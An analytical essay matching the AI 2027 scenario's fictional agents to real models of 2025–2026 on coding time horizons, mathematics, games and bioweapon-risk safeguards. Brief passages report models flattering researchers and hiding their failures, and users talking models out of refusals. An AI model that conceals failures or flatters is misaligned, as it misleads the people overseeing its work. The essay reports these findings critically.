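Anthropic put much more emphasis on long programming tasks when it launched Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported the company's claim that Opus 4 could carry out thousands of steps over hours of work without losing focus. In its announcement, Anthropic cited a test by the Japanese company Rakuten in which the model worked on its own for seven hours restructuring an open-source program. Anthropic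 also made Claude Code, its tool for delegating programming work to the model, generally available the same day.

METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4 is only 101 minutes, but it isn't directly comparable to the seven-hour run. Rakuten's figure is the time the model spent running, while METR's is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Rakuten's test shows that Opus 4 could sometimes do such work, but a single success can't establish a success rate, and Anthropic had every reason to choose a good example.

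Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in late September. Whether it or GPT-5 was the leading model that autumn depends on the measure. METR estimated Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 122 minutes, somewhat below its estimate of 138 minutes for GPT-5 on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, however, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, a little above GPT-5.

Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead on both. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives Opus 4.5's SWE-bench Verified score as 80.9%, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic also gave the model a difficult two-hour engineering exam that it normally sets for job applicants, and said the model scored higher than any previous human candidate. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI* pointed out that the exam tests only technical problem-solving.

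The customers quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* mostly praised the model's work on long tasks. One described a restructuring job that spanned two codebases and used three coordinated agents. Another found that the model passed more tests while using up to 65% fewer tokens. Companies choose the testimonials in their launch posts, so these are evidence of what the model could do at its best but are little evidence of how often it failed.

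### How far to trust the time horizons

The table gives the SWE-bench Verified scores reported by the developers and the 50% time horizons estimated by METR. The older horizons come from a suite of 170 tasks and the newer ones from the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Horizon, older suite | Horizon, newer suite |
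|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 71.7% | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 72.5% | 86 min | 101 min (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August | 74.9% | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 77.2% | 122 min | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 80.9% | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) |

GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% between the two suites, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 122 minutes therefore can't be compared with GPT-5's 214 minutes.

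METR later found a mistake in its method that affected the newer figures too. For each model it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too flat. This pushed the 50% point towards longer tasks for the strongest models. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

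A full 20% cut would reduce GPT-5's 214 minutes to 171 and Opus 4.5's 320 minutes to 256. Opus 4.5 would still be ahead even if the full cut applied to it and not at all to GPT-5.

The choice of tasks is a larger source of error, often a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The newer suite helps mostly with the longest tasks. It has 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the others.

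Comparisons between models are more reliable than the wide intervals make them look. METR notes that the errors are highly correlated, because they come largely from the selection of tasks, which all the models share. If the task suite overstates GPT-5's ability, it probably overstates Opus 4.5's too. The ranking in the table is therefore more reliable than the individual numbers.

The same curve gives a rough estimate of GPT-5's reliability. On the older suite, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 26 minutes. The odds of success at 26 minutes are four to one, so β is about 0.83. The formula then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and an 86% chance on a 15-minute one, which makes it useful for short tasks as long as somebody checks its work.

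Actual results were less smooth than the curve. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR ran an AI agent on a few real software tasks in mid-2025, its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

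### Why o3 came too early

o3 deserves consideration because it was surprisingly strong for its date. METR published its horizon in April 2025, and on the newer suite the estimate is slightly above that of Opus 4, which came out a month later. But o3 was part of the starting point for the forecast. OpenAI had announced the model, with its score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, before AI 2027 appeared. The AI Futures Project says that its forecast for that benchmark started from 72%, which is presumably o3's score rounded up.

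o3 also fails on the simple matter of dates, since OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 in August.

Agent-1 flatters researchers and sometimes hides its failures, but OpenAI's tests had already found comparable behaviour in o3 and, less often, in GPT-5. A real model that flatters people or conceals failures could therefore correspond to either Agent-0 or Agent-1.

### Many small releases and one fictional model

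Anthropic released Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in the autumn. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the end of November. These frequent updates fit AI 2027, which predicts more releases than its story describes (footnote 28).

The "latest public model of late 2025" depends on the month. In early October, OpenAI's was GPT-5 and Anthropic's was Sonnet 4.5. By the end of November, they were GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5. Choosing Opus 4.5 over GPT-5 as the counterpart lengthens its time horizon by half. Both models fit a reasonable reading of the scenario's date, so someone who wants AI 2027 to look accurate can choose whichever one supports that view.

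The steps between releases also varied in size. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a mild improvement on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes on the older suite. The difference was well within the margin of error, so it makes sense to treat the two as versions of one counterpart. The measured horizon more than tripled in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so treating the whole Claude 4 series as one model would hide most of the progress that the comparison is supposed to measure.

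### How well GPT-5 matches Agent-0

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were both released at about the right time to match Agent-0. GPT-5 fits Dean's compute supplement slightly better. The supplement has Agent-0's training end in May 2025, so a release in August would leave about three months for testing and preparation. However, its dates are too rough for this to be strong evidence. GPT-5 was probably trained with much less compute than Agent-0.

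The skills are harder to judge. AI 2027's forecasts for the agents of mid-2025 have to stand in for Agent-0, and its forecasts for Agent-1 can serve as an upper limit. The table compares both with the best real scores at the end of 2025, taken from Epoch AI's review of a survey in which 421 people forecast that year's results. RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, scores the starting code as 0 and a reference solution by human experts as 1. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

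| Benchmark | Mid-2025 agents in AI 2027 | Best real score, end of 2025 | Agent-1 in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% | 80.9% | not given |
| OSWorld | 65% | 72.6% | 80% |
| RE-Bench | not given | 1.13 | 1.3 |
| Cybench | not given | 82% | 85% |

No single model achieved all four scores. The RE-Bench score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have done better.

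The best models at the end of 2025 were still below AI 2027's mid-2025 forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, but nearly at the level of Agent-1 on the hacking benchmark. The 85% forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too demanding, since all the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems. Because the same generation of models falls short of Agent-0 on one benchmark and nearly matches Agent-1 on the other, the comparison can't identify a counterpart with any precision.

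GPT-5 most resembles Agent-0 in its reliability. METR's observations agree closely with AI 2027's description of agents as impressive but unreliable. In its own review, the AI Futures Project judged that description broadly accurate, though it thought coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it had expected. Opus 4.5 is a slightly weaker match, mostly because it was better than the agents AI 2027 described.

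GPT-5 is therefore the best single counterpart to Agent-0, with Opus 4.5 as an early sign of the next stage. This is a judgement about which model fills Agent-0's role in the story, and should not be counted as a successful prediction. Someone who forecast in April 2025 that AI would progress at half the speed described in AI 2027 would also have expected the leading company to have a public model in late 2025 that wrote good code and made foolish mistakes. The observation supports both forecasts about equally.

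The predictions that could easily have failed are a more informative test of the forecast, and their results are mixed. The real training run was probably smaller than predicted, and the SWE-bench Verified score was lower. On METR's 80% time horizon, the AI Futures Project calculates that real models advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from its original timelines model, which reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. Compared with the trajectory it graphed at the time, which contained an error, the figure is 0.66. The first figure better tests the model behind the forecast, but readers in 2025 saw the second trajectory. The review grades all of these predictions without naming any real model as Agent-0.

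The choice of counterpart affects one later prediction, that several competing public models would match or exceed Agent-0 by early 2026. If Agent-0 is GPT-5, Anthropic had already beaten it on METR's tasks by November 2025. If it is Opus 4.5, competitors had only a few months to catch up with a much stronger model.

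## Gemini, mathematics and unfamiliar games

Mathematics and unfamiliar games are a better test than coding of whether real models shared Agent-1's uneven skills, because almost everyone expected progress in coding. AI 2027's main chapters on 2025 and 2026 contain no forecasts about mathematics, yet in about a year real models went from school competitions to problems that had been open for decades. The scenario does forecast that Agent-1 will be bad at video games it has not played. The best real models were also bad at them in early 2026, but by September this was no longer true for short games.

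Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025 and Gemini 3 in November 2025. Both have a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before it answers.

### The contests of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold. In July 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of the 42 points, exactly that year's threshold for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The IMO's coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. A year earlier, Google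 DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

The IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but it did not examine the model or how Google ran it. Google had prepared this version for the contest by training it on theorem-proving data, giving it a collection of good solutions to other problems, and adding general hints on olympiad problems to its instructions. An ordinary Gemini subscriber could not have expected the same score.

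An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. The programmer Simon Willison noted in a blog post on Google's announcement that both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. OpenAI did not take part in the official grading. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said that the model worked under the contest's time limits without tools or internet access, and that three former IMO medallists graded its proofs.

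OpenAI's model responded that it could not solve Problem 6, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. This is better behaviour than that of Agent-1, which sometimes hides its failures, but one honest answer is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

The version of Deep Think that Google sold was less impressive. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that it was good at precise calculation and at using background knowledge, and potentially helpful as a research assistant, but that it had limited creativity and some trouble with citations.

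The other big contest was the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams write programs against the clock. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level. *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that it solved Problem C, an optimisation task that no university team solved. Google said that Gemini solved ten of the twelve problems. OpenAI said that its own system solved all twelve, eleven with GPT-5 and the last with an experimental model.

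The ICPC results fit Agent-1 very well. AI 2027 predicts that Agent-1 will solve well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, and contest problems are about as well specified as coding problems get. Real projects are less clearly specified, which is why METR could find that agents' code passed automated tests and still failed human review.

### From contests to open problems

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI models on problems closer to research than contest problems, whose answers are already known. The set, First Proof, contained ten problems from their own specialised work whose solutions they had not published. According to The Sociable, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then ran an internal model on the same problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises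 proof claim* reports that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and that OpenAI had been confident about one attempt that experts judged to be wrong. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model to refine its arguments.

In the period when AI 2027 has OpenBrain release Agent-1, the best public models could write research-level proofs, but they were usually wrong, and it took an expert to notice. "A scatterbrained employee with PhD-level knowledge" is a fair description of these models.

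Progress after February was very fast. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest section, Tier 4, is meant to challenge research mathematicians. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reports that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% when the section launched in July 2025 to 97.6%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The corrections explain little of the increase. Suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right because of errors. A model that scored 5% on the whole set would then have solved about 9% of the sound problems:

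5% ÷ (1 − 0.42) ≈ 8.6%

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a better reason for caution. The benchmark also checks only the final answer, so a model can score well without producing a proof.

Open problems have no known answers that could have leaked. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a companion paper. One of them showed that δ can be 0.014.

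OpenAI's next batch, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, drew more criticism in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had initially said that there had been no progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade. The theorems may still be correct, but they are weaker evidence of originality than OpenAI made them seem.

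In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, and OpenAI says it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent running for about a century, and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI started the work after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem. The two later alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

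### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family corresponds to one of those problems, about 9% of the attempts led to something OpenAI thought worth publishing.

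Most of the results followed one fixed procedure, but two of the most prominent claims did not. One is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, and the other is a result that confines the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to a narrower region than before. The three-hour average is therefore a poor guide to how long the most prominent results took.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it found the problems in an internal audit and had published about half of the results without full verification.

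Much of the checking relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the collection to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven relevant and only one had a Lean proof.

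A successful Lean check shows only that the code proves the statement written in it. A person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem. The Lean proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found this had happened with Navier–Stokes. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two separate proofs.

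Mathematicians may also learn little from a verified proof. One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was fairly sure the proof was right because it came with a Lean certificate, but wrote that humans had so far apparently understood almost none of the collection. Mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that they believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from it.

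### Checks since October

OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the members checked that the Lean code matched the problem but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained unpublished.

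Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes such a weak existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Edward Witten, who co-wrote that statement, called the result a "very important milestone". Both can be right, because a proof can be an important step without meeting the terms of the prize.

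On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which polynomials a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independent checking programs, but that no thorough review by human mathematicians was known.

In December, two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step in a long OpenAI manuscript on matrix multiplication would settle another question, open since the early 1970s. The question is how many logic gates a circuit needs to decide whether a list contains duplicates. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result and that the available Lean code does not fully cover it.

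| Result | Computer check | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | none reported | nine mathematicians signed a companion paper |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Lean proof, which differs from the paper | mathematicians believe it but learn little from it |
| October manuscripts | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | partial; three withdrawn |
| Yang–Mills existence, October | Lean proof | five physicists confirmed what the code proves |
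| VP ≠ VNP, November | Lean proofs from both companies | no thorough review reported |
| Circuit result, December | incomplete | two outside experts noticed it; no peer review |

Only the first of these had the full human review mathematicians were used to, and it was the only one OpenAI held back until outsiders had worked through the written argument. The later claims rest mostly on software. The software provides strong evidence that the theorems with properly matched Lean proofs are true, but much weaker evidence for the rest, so the total of 722 should not count as 722 solved problems.

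### Why the same training improves mathematics and code

Developers train reasoning models on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt. The program compares the result of a calculation with the known answer, runs tests on code, and uses Lean to check formal proofs. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

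DeepSeek published a version of this method that it used for R1. Its central quantity measures how much better an attempt did than the average of its group:

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25, so training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. (DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.) If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

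The formula is the same whether the score comes from a unit test or a mathematical answer. Habits such as splitting a problem into cases or rechecking a doubtful step can help in both programming and mathematics. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* adds a commercial motive. Verified proofs give developers new training data they know is correct, as good human text is running short, and the same techniques could eventually guarantee that a chip or an aircraft's software behaves as specified.

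Olympiad proofs in ordinary language fit this scheme less neatly, because they have no final number to compare and a program cannot simply run the text. OpenAI's olympiad team said it used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal tools such as Lean. If that works as well as the team suggested, the method could extend to many subjects where nobody can write an automatic test.

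### Two readings of the mathematics

On one reading, AI 2027 depicted AI progress too narrowly. Agent-1 has PhD-level knowledge of every field, but in the scenario it never settles questions that specialists had failed to answer for fifty years. By the autumn of 2026, real models were settling such questions in geometry, fluid dynamics and theoretical computer science. Some of this work seems to have produced new tools, since Root.cz notes that several of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. A model that only recombined known solutions should not have been able to produce new tools.

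Alternatively, mathematics may be where the training method behind the coding models works best. OpenBrain makes Agent-1 good at code partly because a computer can check code. Anyone who believed that explanation in April 2025 could have guessed that mathematics would improve too, even though the scenario left it out.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, particularly the weaknesses. If models had improved evenly at every part of a mathematician's job, they should also have become good at explaining proofs, crediting earlier work and recognising which results matter. Automatic checks reward none of these. Readers found many of the manuscripts barely intelligible, experts found missing citations in the August papers, and the circuit result went unannounced until outsiders pointed it out. Infobae reports that the mathematician Hector Pasten found that the October papers he looked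 at cited other authors better, but on the whole the models improved most at what a program can check.

The progress in mathematics is real, but it is poor evidence for a general jump in ability, and one cannot infer a speed-up of AI research directly from it. A computer can check a proof without a real-world experiment, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

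The 2025 contests add little to the comparison with Agent-1, because a model that codes as well as Agent-1 ought to do well in them. But the strongest internal models' work on open problems in autumn 2026 goes beyond any checkable reasoning AI 2027 describes Agent-1 doing, even with the unverified manuscripts heavily discounted.

### Pokémon, with help

AI 2027 says Agent-1 is bad at "even simple long-horizon tasks, like beating video games it ...". Such games are hard because they are both long and unfamiliar, but each of the best-known game experiments tests mainly one of these difficulties.

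Pokémon games test how well a model handles a long task. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders in *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s game that children routinely finish. The software around the model provided screenshots, a simple memory for notes and commands for pressing buttons.

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* that May, on a livestream run by Joel Zhang, an engineer who does not work for Google. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 puts the first completed run at 813 hours and a second at about 406, compared with roughly 30 for a person. Zhang's software gave the model much more help than Claude had. It read information directly from the game's memory, kept a map of explored areas, and let the model call on specialised copies of Gemini, each with its own instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.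 Zhang warned against using the runs to compare Gemini with Claude, because the two had different tools.

Pokémon is also a familiar game, and the models were trained on the many walkthroughs online. This knowledge sometimes misled them. Google's report describes Gemini searching for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game. The runs therefore show that a 2025 model could complete a very long task slowly, with a lot of support and some knowledge of what was coming. That roughly fits AI 2027's description of Agent-1 as an employee who thrives under careful management. The runs are weak evidence about how a model would do at games it has never seen.

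### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small, original games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on both whether a system finishes and how many moves it needs compared with people, so a score of 0.50% does not mean that a model won one game in 200.

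That was still the best score of any frontier model when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, according to its revised figures. It came from Claude Opus 4.6, one of the world's best coding models, which Anthropic had released only weeks earlier. In AI 2027, Agent-1 is on public sale at about this time. The low score is strong evidence of the weakness AI 2027 describes.

The foundation later measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. In a second test the same day, with different software around the model, Astra scored 99.9%.

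The difference between Astra's two scores comes from that software, which developers call a harness. A harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play stays in view. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's model. The second one used features that OpenAI designed for managing its model's context, meaning the text and images the model can take into account at once. A model that loses track of what an earlier move did has to repeat it to find out, which lowers its score because the test counts moves.

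The better figure for comparing companies is 62.7%, because it does not mix the quality of a model with the quality of its maker's harness. But AI 2027 is about what a company's system can do, and OpenBrain would certainly give Agent-1 its own context management, so 99.9% is more relevant to the scenario. Even 62.7% is far too high for a model that is "bad" at unfamiliar games.

The test has two limitations. Developers had six months to prepare for this kind of game, even if they had not seen the particular games used. The games are also short compared with *Pokémon*, so a high score does not show how a model would cope with a new game that takes a person 30 hours, which is closer to what AI 2027 meant.

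Agent-1's weakness at games therefore helps date its real counterpart. A model from early 2026 should share the weakness, and the best ones did. In AI 2027, OpenBrain remedies it with Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 and is trained on "lots of video games". Real models had largely overcome the weakness about four months earlier, at least in short games.

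## Biology and hacking warnings from the models of 2025

In AI 2027, Agent-1 is a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. Real developers warned about both dangers in 2025, but on very different evidence. In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, and the largest laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit to beginners. In hacking, attackers used a model to break into real organisations, though outsiders questioned how much of the work it did on its own.

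People discussing these warnings often merge three separate claims: that a company treats a danger threshold as reached, that an experiment has measured how much a model helps people cause harm, and that somebody has caused harm with it. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a company can add safeguards before anyone has measured an effect, and criminals can misuse a model that its developer never classed as dangerous.

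### What ASL-3 and "High" mean

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 it released every model under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the higher threshold for ASL-3 as the ability to significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education acquire, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

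Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The main new safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic added them because users can sometimes talk a model out of its refusals, whereas OpenBrain relies on Agent-1 to refuse malicious requests. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups. OpenBrain is still working towards that level of security when it releases Agent-1.

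OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the "High" level for biology and chemistry in its Preparedness Framework, which covers models that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the level as a precaution to ChatGPT agent, which researches questions online and operates a web browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August, with the same caveat.

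An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause biological harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a security organisation outside the industry, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. The praise is reasonable, but because OpenAI acted without proof, the "High" label does not prove that the agent would enable a novice to cause such harm.

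### The tests behind the two decisions

Anthropic's most direct test was a planning trial. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group and 63% for the group with Opus 4, and calculated the uplift as a ratio:

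uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it ≈ 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.7, and Anthropic concluded that it did not need the extra safeguards.

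With such small groups, the ratio is very imprecise. Both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), so the trial could not reliably place Opus 4 on either side of Anthropic's limits. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%, which nobody could score if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the grading scheme, so outsiders can't tell whether the scale stops there.

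Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on long virology tasks, and Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. But it beat human experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and well short of Anthropic's warning level of 27.

OpenAI's evidence was also incremental. The company thought its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it. On a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median PhD scientist.

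The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at tasks that required gathering information from many sources, and about as good at other tasks. ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required a literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which exaggerates the difference. The pattern still fits AI 2027 closely, because web access is part of what makes Agent-1 dangerous in biology.

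OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to try the model for a few hours each. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's wrong details could set back even semi-experienced people by months. OpenAI's definition of High concerns novices, so this evidence supports a somewhat different worry.

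Most developers had published less than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial on people, although Ho and Berg mention that Meta had run one for its older Llama 3. Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

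### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people in a real laboratory, because making a weapon is much harder than writing a plan for one. The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers commonly use to deliver genes into cells.

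Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. These included Opus 4, which had led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, and GPT-5 after its release in August. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference far too small to be meaningful.

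This result does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few did, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

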